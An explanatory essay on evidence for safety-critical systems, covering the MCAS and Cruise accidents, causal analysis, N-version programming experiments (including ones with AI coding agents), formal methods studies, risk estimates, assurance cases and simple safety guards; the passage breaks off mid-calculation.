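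Indonesia's investigators, the KNKT, reported in 2019 that the Lion Air sensor read about 21 degrees too high after a repair shop miscalibrated it. They traced MCAS's reliance on a single sensor to Boeing's untested assumption that a crew would quickly recognise and counter an unwanted activation. Because of this assumption, Boeing classed the failure as "major" rather than "catastrophic", which determined how much rigour the rest of the design received. The rule that no single failure may lead to catastrophe therefore did not prevent Boeing from using only one sensor.

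Boeing had some evidence against that belief. A US House committee reported in 2020 that pilots in Boeing's simulator typically reacted in about four seconds, but that one test pilot had taken more than ten, a delay that Boeing's engineers recorded as catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing had simulated the tail movement but not the sensor fault that would cause it. A real fault also made the control column shake to warn of a stall, and set off alerts about airspeed and altitude. The Lion Air crew had to deal with all of these at once and countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control.

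The same aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight. That crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the electric motor that moves the tail and landed safely. A few successful trials could not have established the assumption, because it held for that crew but not for the next.

After the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to remind crews of the procedure for switching off the motor, and let the aircraft keep flying. This replaced the refuted assumption with a narrower one, that pilots who know the procedure will cope. The narrower assumption failed 123 days later, on the Ethiopian flight. The crew did switch off the motor, but by then they were flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the backup hand wheel extremely hard to turn. They switched the motor on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

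A proof about the MCAS code alone would have missed the problem, as at Warsaw. But a proof that no single sensor fault can bring down the aircraft would have needed a premise such as "the crew counters every activation within a few seconds, whatever else is happening". Writing that premise down would have suggested testing it with ordinary airline crews in a simulator, with all the alarms going. The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors and does not act if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can always overpower it by pulling on the column. Safety now depends much less on how fast pilots diagnose the fault.

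### A driverless taxi in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

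Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate, and published Exponent's findings in January 2024. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. It was programmed to leave the traffic lane after a minor side impact, since a stationary car can cause further crashes. It would have stayed where it was after a frontal collision. A side camera had the woman's legs in view throughout, but the software did not track them as part of a person.

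The developers had assumed, in effect, that if a car detects a side impact and no person in its path, nobody is underneath it. Given that assumption, pulling over was reasonable, and a proof that the car pulls over exactly when specified would have succeeded. More accurate rules for avoiding collisions would not have helped either, because the danger began after the collision.

A hazard analysis could have caught this failure by asking where a pedestrian may end up after a crash. If someone was close to the car just before the impact and has since disappeared from its sensors, the car can stay still until a person has looked, which doesn't require better vision. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. The drawback is that a stationary taxi blocks the road, sometimes in front of an ambulance.

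This investigation might also have ended too early. Cruise's first written report to the federal road safety regulator did not mention that the taxi had dragged the pedestrian. An investigator relying on that report would have concluded that a human driver had caused the injuries and that the taxi had merely been in the way. In November 2024, the company admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

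### What one accident can establish

A single accident can refute a claim that something always or never happens, however many times the system had worked safely before. It can also reveal a hazard that nobody had identified, which statistical tests seldom do. A well-investigated accident is among the best evidence of what engineers have left out of their model of the world, although such accidents have usually killed people.

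The Warsaw crew exceeded the limits for both airspeed and tailwind, so the crash refuted the claim that crews keep within those limits. It did not refute the claim that the brakes work promptly whenever a crew keeps within them, but it led Leyman to a calculation that showed how narrowly that claim held.

Investigators can learn almost nothing from one accident about how often similar ones will happen. Cruise's cars had driven roughly 5 million miles without a driver, and one event over that distance is statistically compatible with any rate from one per 0.9 million miles to one per 200 million. In its recall notice, Cruise estimated a rate between one per 10 million miles and one per 100 million. That range is too wide to decide whether the cars were acceptable, though the fault was clearly worth fixing at any rate within it.

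Hindsight is harder to correct for. After a crash, people know which of the many assumptions to examine, and the warning signs look obvious. Ladkin doubted that it made sense to blame the Warsaw pilots for missing something in the manual that a former chief engineer had noticed only with a lot of hindsight. Leyman warned that people could use his figures to justify almost any explanation they liked.

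Investigators also have to stop asking "why?" somewhere, and where they stop affects what gets fixed. In 2022, Ethiopia's investigators blamed an electrical problem for the false sensor reading on Flight 302. The NTSB thought a bird had probably hit the sensor, and complained that the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to the crew's performance. The Ethiopian account would lead to changes in the wiring, and the NTSB's to changes in pilot training. Under either account, the more basic mistake was letting a reading from one sensor move the tail.

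### Testing each causal link

Ladkin wanted a stricter way to decide what counts as a cause. His method, which became known as Why-Because Analysis, uses the philosopher David Lewis's account of causation. Event A is a cause of event B if, in the possible worlds most like ours where A did not happen, B did not happen either. Analysts list every event, condition and decision that may have mattered, and ask colleagues for any they have missed. They draw an arrow from one item to another only if the first passes Lewis's test as a cause of the second. They then check whether the causes of each event are together enough to explain it, because if they aren't, something is missing.

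A much shortened version for Warsaw looks like this:

| What happened | Because |
|---|---|
| The aircraft hit the embankment | It left the runway at 72 knots, and the embankment stood 90 metres beyond the end |
| It left the runway at 72 knots | It landed fast and far along, the braking began late, and the tyres gripped poorly |
| The braking began late | The spoilers and reversers needed load on both legs, the left leg had too little, and the wheels were not spinning |
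| The left leg had too little load | The wings were still producing lift, and the aircraft was banked to the right |

Each entry on the right is a claim that someone can dispute separately, and evidence like Leyman's stopping distances settles such disputes. If the spoilers and reversers had unlocked earlier, the aircraft would have stopped at 2,745 metres, so the unlocking condition passes the test. The excess speed and the aquaplaning also pass. By this test the accident had several causes, so anyone who asks whether it was the pilots or the software is wrongly assuming there was only one.

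Drawing every causal link also exposes causes that an investigation omitted. All the causal paths in Ladkin's analysis run through the embankment, for which the Polish authorities were responsible. The Polish commission did not include it among the causes, and recommended only that the country's handbook for pilots mention it. *The A320 Accident in Warsaw* reports that a later, fuller graph by Michael Höhl and Ladkin revealed other fundamental factors that the commission had described but not listed as causes.

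Analysts have to test every causal link because A can cause B, and B can cause C, without A causing C. Suppose an engine catches fire, the crew shut it down, and the aircraft lands safely. The fire caused the shutdown, and the shutdown made the safe landing possible. But the fire did not cause the safe landing, since the aircraft would have landed safely without it.

The test still requires judgement. To decide what would have happened otherwise, analysts need a model of the aircraft and the runway, and that model can be wrong. The answer can also depend on how they describe the event. By Leyman's estimate, there would still have been a four-second delay if the aircraft had landed level, so the bank to the right was a cause of the delay lasting nine seconds but not of there being a delay. And if two faults are each enough to cause a crash, the simple test identifies neither as a cause, because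 removing only one would not prevent the crash.

No check can guarantee that the first list of events was complete, and a finished graph doesn't show which cause to remove. Leyman understood from informal contacts that Lufthansa advised its crews to use less than full flap in extreme weather, which reduces the aircraft's tendency to float above the runway. He also heard that Airbus introduced new logic that sheds part of the lift immediately at touchdown but leaves enough for the pilots to take off again.

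## Experiments on safety methods and on expert judgement

Investigators can often establish why a particular aircraft or taxi harmed people, but they can seldom tell whether a stricter development method would have prevented it, because nobody built the same system again using that method. To find out whether a method works, researchers have to give similar people the same task, vary the method and measure the results. They have done this for only a few methods, mostly with students writing small programs.

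### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In *N-version programming*, several teams separately write a program from the same specification. The versions run at once, and the system acts on the answer most of them give. The hope is that different teams make different mistakes, so the majority is nearly always right.

If the versions fail independently, a majority vote among them fails far less often than any single version. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) gives the example of three versions that each fail on one input in a million. The chance that two or more fail on the same input is then about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or 3 × 10⁻¹². At one input per second, each version would fail about once every 12 days, but the majority would be wrong only about once in 10,000 years.

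By the mid-1980s, engineers were using a two-program form of the idea. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their results differed. Swedish State Railways also used two programs, and turned signals red when their results differed. Neither system could detect an error if both programs produced the same wrong result.

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson, then at the University of California at Irvine, tested the assumption of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven of their students each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide whether to launch an interceptor based on radar points and 15 mostly geometric conditions. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other.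 Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran it on a million more and compared its answers with those of a 28th program that they had good reason to trust.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave the right answer on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But the programs often failed on the same tests. Given their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests if their failures had been independent. This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed. A program from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and a program from California failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably have had none in common.

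Some students had made the same mistake. For example, three points lie on a line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. But Eckhardt and Lee had shown in 1985 that programs can fail together without sharing a mistake, just because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are hard, and that each program fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails on 1 input in 1,000, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 1 in a million. Instead they fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all inputs, or 1 in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

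Voting still reduced failures. Knight and Leveson later reported that groups of three programs failed on about 40 tests in a million, compared with 700 for the average single program. That is an improvement of about 18 times, but it would have been more than 600 times if the programs had failed independently. The experiment's main weakness is that it used one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers. Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other programs, and that it did not mean the method never works.

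### Criticism and reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students objected to the experiment. They argued that Knight and Leveson had measured their own "casual programming process" rather than the disciplined method developed at UCLA. They considered 200 acceptance tests far too few for life-critical software, and thought a six-page specification left little room for different designs. In UCLA's later study of six programs, the developers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

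Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). The students had tested their programs themselves, and the 200 tests only checked that the programs were fit for the experiment. The shorter specification left more room for different designs than UCLA's 64-page one, which prescribed algorithms and even intermediate results. They also pointed out that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because a vote fails when most versions are wrong on the same input, whatever the cause. They found no sign that the UCLA study had tested for this.

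The best answer to Knight and Leveson's critics came from a group led by Eckhardt at NASA, which repeated the experiment with 20 programs written at four universities, using a development method close to UCLA's. The group, which included John Kelly, one of the critics, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently. A stricter process might still reduce shared failures, but Knight and Leveson were right that its supporters would have to show this by experiment.

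Experiments like Knight and Leveson's can show that versions of a program do not fail independently, but no experiment could show that very reliable versions are as independent as an airliner needs. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and fail together at 10⁻⁷ per hour. Researchers who ran them for 100 years would probably see no shared failure. If they then assumed independence, they would claim a failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, when the true rate is over 300 times higher.

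### Versions written by language models

The other obstacle to N-version programming was its cost, which language models have almost eliminated. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with the original specification. They requested 69 programs, using different combinations of 23 models, five coding tools and three programming languages. Forty-eight passed all 200 acceptance tests.

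| Per million tests | Knight and Leveson, 27 programs | Ron and colleagues, 48 programs |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Tests on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, predicted by independence | 126 | 115 |
| Average failures of one program | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures of a vote among three | about 40 | 131 |

Most of the shared failures came from one misunderstanding. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If two points are 10 metres apart and the third lies halfway between them but 10 centimetres off the line, a circle with a radius of 5 metres covers them all, but the circle through all three has a radius of about 125 metres. This mistake appeared in programs in all three languages, written by models from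 several companies.

Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. The average number of failures fell by two thirds, but the gain was very uneven. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 68 percent never failed. The other 5,452 failed on an average of about 416 tests, close to the maximum of 419. Voting therefore removed nearly all the failures or hardly any, depending on whether two of the three programs shared a misunderstanding. A developer who picks one group of three cannot know in advance which kind it is.

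The main weakness is again that the experiment used only one problem. The specification and several papers about its typical faults have also been public for decades, so the models may have been trained on them.

A broader study suggests that the pattern is general. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs in a vote came from the same model, the share of that gain was below 30 percent. Using different models made much more difference than changing the language or the wording of the request.

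Contest problems have short, precise statements, so this study barely tests the effect of ambiguous requirements. Nogueira and colleagues also assume that every test is equally hard when they calculate the gain from independence. Part of the shortfall may therefore come from differences in difficulty, the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described, rather than from a bias the models share, though the cause doesn't matter to someone relying on the vote.

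### Formal against informal development

Formal methods aim to prevent faults, whereas N-version programming aims to tolerate them. In *Investigating the influence of formal methods* (1997), Pfleeger and Hatton studied an information system for air traffic controllers that the British company Praxis had built for the Civil Aviation Authority. The system had about 200,000 lines of C. According to Tian's lecture slides (2014), the developers used formal specification languages for some of the code, state-transition diagrams for the concurrent parts, and pseudocode for the user interface. Pfleeger and Hatton could therefore compare several methods within one product.

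The delivered system had about 0.75 faults per thousand lines, approaching a tenth of the rate in comparable air traffic systems, and productivity was no worse than usual. But Pfleeger and Hatton found no compelling evidence that formal design alone had made the code better, and they gave some of the credit to thorough unit testing. The developers chose a method to suit each part instead of assigning methods at random, so a difference in faults could come from the method or from the difficulty of the part. A comparison with other companies' systems has the same problem, because Praxis employed unusually skilled people.

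Sobel and Clarkson (2002) came closer to a controlled experiment. Twenty teams of undergraduates each wrote a program to schedule lifts. Some teams specified the program in first-order logic, and the others used no formal analysis. The programs of the teams that used logic were correct far more often. Sobel and Clarkson concluded that formal analysis during development produces "better" programs.

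In *Comments on Formal Methods Application*, Berry and Tichy welcomed Sobel and Clarkson's experiment because rigorous evaluation of formal methods was scarce, and they called Pfleeger and Hatton's results inconclusive. But they did not accept that the experiment supported its conclusion. The students in the formal group had volunteered for extra teaching in formal methods, so they may have been keener or more able, and they had received more instruction. Any of these differences could have led to better programs even if the formal methods themselves had no effect. Sobel and Clarkson could have ruled out most of these explanations by randomly assigning the volunteers to either the formal methods teaching or an equally demanding course on testing.

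Later research has added little. Pawelczyk's *Investigating the Usefulness of Formal Methods for Developing Industrial Software Systems* reviews the industrial evidence and draws its conclusions from 12 primary studies. The bug counts from CompCert and the three distributed systems are better evidence that proof removes coding faults, but they don't show whether testing would have removed as many for the same money.

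### Formal notation or careful rewriting

Engineers who translate requirements into a formal notation regularly find mistakes in them. Standards treat this as a reason to ask for more formality, but the notation may not be what helps. Habli and Rae (2014), in *Formalism of Requirements for Safety-Critical Software*, list five possible explanations:

- The notation is more precise.
- Rewriting the requirements in any new form reveals mistakes.
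- The people who use formal methods are experts and would have found the mistakes anyway.
- The work takes a long time, and any careful reader given that long would find them.
- Software tools find them.

The zoo's turnstile shows why the second explanation is plausible. Its specification had no clause for the case of more pushes than coins. Someone rewriting it as a table, with one row each for fewer pushes than coins, equal numbers, and more pushes than coins, would have had to fill in the last row. Writing such a table requires no mathematics and costs far less than writing a formal specification, so a company has good reason to want to know which explanation is right.

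Habli and Rae proposed an experiment in which people would rewrite faulty requirements in a new notation, and researchers would count the problems they found. The researchers would vary the formality of the new notation, how much it differs from the old one, the participants' expertise, the time allowed and the amount of automation. If increasing one factor leads people to find more problems, whatever the other factors are, that factor is a cause. Habli and Rae wanted a "champion" for each explanation to agree beforehand that the test was fair, so that the champions of the losing explanations would find it harder to dismiss the result.

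The design is sensible but large. Five factors at two levels give 32 combinations, so ten people per combination would make 320 participants. Researchers also cannot assign expertise at random, so Berry and Tichy's kind of objection would still apply to that factor. Habli and Rae acknowledged that they did not yet know how large the task or the groups should be, and suggested starting with students. They also warned that a benefit might appear only for certain kinds of system, or only when several practices are used together. A smaller experiment would still be useful. Two groups could receive the same requirements and number of hours, with one group rewriting the requirements as tables and the other rewriting them in logic.

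### Risk estimates for an ammonia store

Developers need to know which dangers deserve the most effort. They usually learn this from a risk analysis, which estimates how often each possible accident will happen and how much harm it will do. Around 2000, seven teams of professional analysts independently analysed the same ammonia storage facility in a European project called ASSURANCE. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen et al., 2002) describes the outcome.

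The teams' estimates of the frequency of the same accident scenarios differed by orders of magnitude, and their estimates of the consequences also differed widely. The coordinators of ASSURANCE broke the analyses into small steps and traced these differences to the teams' assumptions, data and calculation methods. Eleven teams had analysed an ammonia plant in a similar exercise about ten years earlier, and their results had also varied greatly.

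Suppose a regulator limits the yearly risk of death for a plant's nearest neighbour to 1 in 100,000. If one team estimates the risk from the plant at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in a million, the plant's approval depends on which team its owner hired. The difference matters much less for setting priorities, because the teams that estimated probabilities agreed well on which scenarios were worst. Any of them could have told the owner what to fix first. Teams that considered only an accident's potential severity, not its likelihood, sometimes ranked the scenarios completely differently.

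Such exercises cannot show that the estimates are right, because nobody knows the true risk of the plant. If the estimates differ widely, most of them must be wrong. But estimates that agree could also be wrong, because separate analyses, like separately written programs, do not necessarily fail independently. The teams could, for example, have used the same handbook with a mistake in it.

### When a safety expert's judgement is reliable

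Knight and Leveson collected some rare data on how well developers judge their own work. They asked the students to estimate the reliability of their programs, and the median of the 21 estimates was 0.95. Knight and Leveson took this to mean the chance of a right answer on each test, which would make the students much too pessimistic, because the median program failed only about once in 10,000 tests, not once in 20. But if some students meant the chance that their program had no faults at all, they were much too confident, since at least 21 of the 27 programs had a fault. An assessor who asks experts for "the reliability" of something without saying exactly what the number refers to can easily misread the answers.

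Practitioners surveyed by Gleirscher and Nyokabi said that safety decisions depend mainly on expert opinion. In *Forecasts or Fortune-Telling* (2017), Rae and Alexander reviewed evidence from several disciplines, rather than running an experiment, to find out when such opinions about risk are valid. People trust a safety analysis more if experts made the estimates, if there were several experts, and if a formal procedure was used to collect and combine their views. Rae and Alexander asked whether these practices improve the accuracy of the estimates as much as people's confidence in them, and found reason for caution.

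Experts develop good judgement when their field is regular and they quickly find out whether they were right. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed on these two conditions in 2009, after years of disagreeing about expert intuition. Weather forecasters meet both conditions, and can check 100 forecasts of a 30 percent chance of rain within a year. A safety engineer who judges 100 different accidents to be once-in-10,000-year events should expect to see one of them in a century. If the engineer underestimates each accident's frequency by a factor of ten, there will be about one accident in a decade, which could easily be mistaken for bad luck.

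The same engineer may be an excellent judge of how pumps corrode or where operators take shortcuts, because those things happen every week. So it is safer to ask experts about the parts of an accident they have often seen, and to calculate the probability of the rare combination from their answers. The result still depends on whether the parts are independent, and experts have much less experience of that.

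### Strict standards and little measured evidence

IEC 61508 and similar standards recommend stricter practices for more critical software. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini considered this reasonable in principle but found little hard evidence that the practices improve the chances of success. They were astonished that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what compliance shows about a system's dependability. They also complained that nobody recorded how often "proved" properties turned out to be false, even though formal methods had improved and people had much more experience with them.

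The practices may still be useful, but we cannot tell from the good safety record of airliners how much the standards help, because pilots and cautious design changes also contribute to it.

McDermid replies that nobody can measure the effect of a standard on accidents. A project's outcome depends on its engineers, managers, tools and resources as well as on the standard, and companies interpret the same standard differently. The rarity of accidents also supports his claim. If a better standard halved the rate of software-caused accidents from one in 100 million flying hours to one in 200 million, researchers would need about 50 accidents under the weaker standard to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual level of significance. A fleet of 5,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take more than 300 years to have that many.

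He suggests testing whether higher levels in a standard reduce uncertainty more than lower ones do. Researchers would write out the argument behind each requirement, list the doubts that remain, and compare the levels. They could begin with experts working on paper, then move on to students, and finally use companies' own data. McDermid suspected that some standards would fail, and named the European standard for railway software as an example. The first stage needs few resources and could reveal a badly designed standard. But it relies on experts to judge how much doubt remains, so only the later stages could show whether their judgement was right.

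Developers should keep the records that Littlewood and Strigini asked for, even though a trial of whole standards is impossible. If developers registered 300 proved properties and none later turned out to be false, they could claim with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 proof in 100 is misleading. The claim would be justified only if people had searched for counterexamples as hard as the Utah researchers did with CompCert. The register would also give assessors the figures they lack for estimating a proved program's probability of perfection. Littlewood and Strigini blame commercial secrecy for part of the lack of records, and suppliers are unlikely to publish their false proofs unless customers or regulators require it.

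Researchers could also test hazard analysis methods on past accidents, where the hazard is already known. They could give several teams a system's design documents from before an accident, with the names changed, and randomly assign each team a method. They would then compare the methods by the share of teams that found the hazard, such as a pedestrian trapped under a stationary car. Obscure accidents and serious near misses would be more suitable than famous cases, which participants might recognise.

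## Combining evidence and deciding how much rigour to pay for

Regulators have to approve or refuse a system long before anyone can run a proper trial of the methods behind it. They may have a proof about one component, a few thousand test results, the service record of an older product and the opinions of several engineers. There is no generally accepted formula for combining these into a single verdict. The most common approach is to set in advance the methods developers must use, with stricter methods required when the possible harm is worse.

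### Integrity levels

The IEC 61508 standard has four *safety integrity levels*. For a system in continuous use, the lowest level corresponds to a target of 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and the highest to 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸. The standard recommends stricter software methods at each higher level. DO-178C, the guidance for software in civil aircraft, uses letters instead, from E for software that cannot affect safety to A for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft. Rushby (2017) lists how many objectives developers must meet:

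| Level | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 33 |
| B | 69 | 21 |
| C | 62 | 8 |
| D | 26 | 5 |

Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but it requires independent checks for 12 more objectives than Level B does. One of the extra objectives concerns testing. Suppose a program should raise an aircraft's spoilers when the left leg and the right leg of the landing gear both carry weight. At Level C, the tests must run every statement at least once, which a single landing on both legs does. At Level B, the condition must also come out false, so the testers might add a case with no weight on either leg. A program with "or" instead of "and" would pass both tests. At Level A, the testers must show that each leg can change the result by itself. They have to try the left leg alone and the right leg alone, and either test exposes the mistake.

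These objectives make coding errors less likely, but meeting all 71 does not establish a failure rate. Rushby's *Architecture, Arguments, Confidence* puts the practical limit for testing at about 10⁻³ and calls software failure rates below that "notoriously hard" to quantify. A supplier who says "our software meets the highest level, so it fails less than once in 100 million hours" is presenting a target as a result. The target determined the methods, and nobody has measured whether they achieve it.

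Rushby also asks what a developer loses by working at a lower level. If the evidence at Level A makes a compelling and valid case, the evidence at Level D, with 45 fewer objectives, must make a weaker one, but the guidance gives no measure of how much weaker. Rushby (2016), in *Assurance Cases and their Evidence Arguments*, would use a modest record of failure-free operation to back up confidence that a program has no faults. The levels are a reasonable way to allocate effort, but someone still has to argue that the effort was enough for each system.

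### Assurance cases

An *assurance case*, or safety case, is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) traces the idea to a British committee of the 1970s. The committee found that detailed safety rules encouraged people to comply without thinking and were often out of date by the time they took effect. Britain began to require operators to assess their own risks and justify their precautions.

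A badly argued case can be as empty as thoughtless compliance. Bloomfield and Rushby set out a stricter version in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Its parts are easiest to see in an example. The Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 had moved off after a collision, so a developer might want to argue for this claim: after hitting a person, the taxi does not drive off with that person underneath. The argument could rest on three further claims:

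- After any contact it detects, the taxi stays still until a remote operator releases it. The evidence is a proof about the program.
- The operator releases it only if nobody is underneath. The evidence is a series of trials with operators and dummies.
- The taxi detects every contact with a person. Bloomfield and Rushby call this kind of supporting condition a *side-claim*.

If all three are true, the main claim must be true. Assurance 2.0 generally requires every step to be deductive in this way, so that any doubt is about a stated claim and not about whether one claim follows from others.

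Anyone reviewing the case can attach a *defeater*, a recorded doubt. For the taxi, a defeater might be that the sensors miss a person whom the car touches at walking speed. The developers must refute it with evidence, change the design, or accept it as a residual risk and explain why it is negligible. They keep refuted doubts on file so that later reviewers can see whether someone has already considered theirs. Bloomfield and Rushby regard complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards in assurance, and also recommend writing a full counter-case arguing that the system is unsafe.

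A test result is different from the conclusion people want to draw from it. A test might show that operators spotted a dummy in all 300 trials, when people want to conclude that operators will spot a real person at night, in the rain, near the end of a shift. Drawing that conclusion requires a theory of how the trials resemble real use, which reviewers can examine.

Finally, the conclusion must be *indefeasible*, meaning that the assessors cannot think of any credible new information that would change their judgement. This demanding standard forces people to look for problems, but it is limited by what the assessors can think of. A team that had never imagined a shadow confusing a vision system could honestly have declared its argument indefeasible. The standard is much more convincing for a device with one input line than for a car on a public road.

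### Weighing weak evidence with strong

A proof and an expert's opinion shouldn't count equally. To compare pieces of evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby use a measure from the statistician I. J. Good. For evidence E and claim C it is

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

The ratio inside the brackets is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the operators have a 99 percent chance of passing the dummy trials if the claim about them is true, and a 10 percent chance if it is false. If they pass, the ratio is 9.9, and an assessor who had thought the claim 50 percent likely should now be about 91 percent sure of it.

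If an expert who approves 99 percent of true claims but also 90 percent of false ones then approves the claim, the ratio is 1.1, and the assessor's confidence rises only from 90.8 to 91.6 percent. Ten such approvals would raise it to about 96 percent, but only if the reviewers make their mistakes independently. The experiments with separately written programs and the risk analyses of the ammonia store give little reason to expect that. A large amount of weak evidence is therefore often worth less than it seems, and can be worth less than one test that a bad system would probably fail.

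### The dispute over formal arguments and numerical confidence

Some researchers want to write assurance arguments in formal logic so that a computer can check them. In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon reviewed 20 papers that propose this and found that none offered substantial evidence of a benefit. He also warns that few of the managers, operators and maintenance engineers who use a safety case throughout a system's life read formal logic.

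His most important objection concerns what deduction can achieve. The writer of a typical safety case argues that the developers searched adequately for hazards and dealt with every one they found, so all the hazards are under control. This does not follow, because an adequate search can miss something. Changing the first premise to "the developers have found all the hazards" makes the conclusion follow, but only moves the doubt from the inference to the premise.

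Graydon is right, though moving the doubt can still be useful. Engineers can easily sign a statement that "the search was adequate", but few would willingly sign one saying they have found every hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby also avoid part of the burden by keeping the claims in ordinary language. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes software that applies automated logical reasoning to Assurance 2.0 cases, so people can have the checks without reading the logic. An experiment like the one Habli and Rae proposed for requirements could test whether the checks find flaws that a careful reader would miss.

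The argument over numbers is sharper. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 techniques for calculating how confident a safety case should make its reader. They found implausible results for nine. For the other three they had no suitable worked example to build on. One technique, which rates how well the evidence supports each claim on a scale from 0 to 1, gave these results for a system with 21 hazards:

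| Situation | Rating of the claim that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| Good evidence for every hazard | 0.801 |
| Evidence for one hazard almost worthless | 0.765 |
| The same, but with 19 of the other hazards described as one | 0.079 |

In the second row, the technique lets good evidence about other things mask a serious problem. In the third, only the way somebody drew up the list has changed; the system and the evidence are the same. Another technique gave 90 percent confidence in safety when the assessor was almost certain that the list of hazards was complete, and 86 percent when they were almost certain that it was incomplete.

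Most proposers supported their technique with a single plausible example. The two exceptions were an experiment with 31 students and a survey in which 13 of 21 experts expected more accurate assessments. Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody could justify using the numbers these techniques produce to decide which critical systems to deploy.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, accept much of this criticism, including of their own earlier method, which they no longer recommend for general use. That method multiplied the confidence in the separate claims or, more cautiously, added up the doubts. With 20 claims at 95 percent confidence each, multiplying gives 36 percent confidence overall and adding up the doubts leaves zero, so almost any large case would seem to deserve little or no confidence.

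In the new method, assessors first decide how the claims combine. If testing and code analysis are different ways of finding the same faults, the second can only add to the confidence from the first. If each claim covers a different part of the problem, the assessors average their confidence in the claims. They then multiply the result by their confidence in the side-claim. For example, if they are 90 percent confident that the developers have dealt with the listed hazards, and almost certain of the side-claim that the list is complete, the result is about 90 percent. If they are almost certain that the list is incomplete, the result falls to about 0.1 percent.

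More importantly, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate nothing until the assessors have accepted the argument as logically sound. A case with one almost worthless piece of evidence would never reach the calculation, which answers the worst counterexamples. They have a weaker answer to the objection that the result depends on how people divide up the hazards. Averaging one claim at 95 percent with one at 50 percent gives 72.5 percent, but if the assessors split the first into ten claims at 95 percent, the average rises to 90.9 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived, because a test campaign cut into ten parts would support less confidence in each part. That is true of tests, but someone can split a hazard into ten without weakening any evidence. Weighting each hazard by its share of the risk would solve the problem, but nobody knows the shares.

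The reply shows that the new method survives particular counterexamples, but not that two teams assessing the same case would arrive at similar numbers, which was the first test Graydon and Holloway proposed. If the teams' numbers are not similar, they cannot be measuring confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby give numbers a supporting role, mainly to compare arguments and to find where more evidence would help most. They note that words can mislead too, as when officials read "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion. But before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on risk figures while engineers had serious doubts about the seals in cold weather. For now, a safety decision should not depend on whether the calculated confidence is 90 percent or 95.

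### A simple guard for a complex system

Developers can also change the system so that the decision needs less evidence. A *guard* is a simple, strongly checked component that monitors a complex one and intervenes when it leaves safe limits. Developers prove as much as they can about the guard and accept weaker evidence about the complex component. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this where a good answer is hard to produce but easy to check.

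Farrell and colleagues describe a simulated warehouse in which a robot hangs from a ceiling gantry and a monitor checks its distance from a human worker. Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre per second and takes half a second to stop, and a person may be walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second. In half a second the two get at most 1.3 metres closer. A guard that stops the robot whenever the person is nearer than that needs only a few lines of code, and its proof does not depend on how the robot plans its work.

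The gain in confidence can be large. Suppose that the complex part does something dangerous in one situation in 1,000, and that assessors are 99 percent sure that the guard never misses a danger. Even if they assume that a faulty guard is completely useless, the chance of harm in each situation is

0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵

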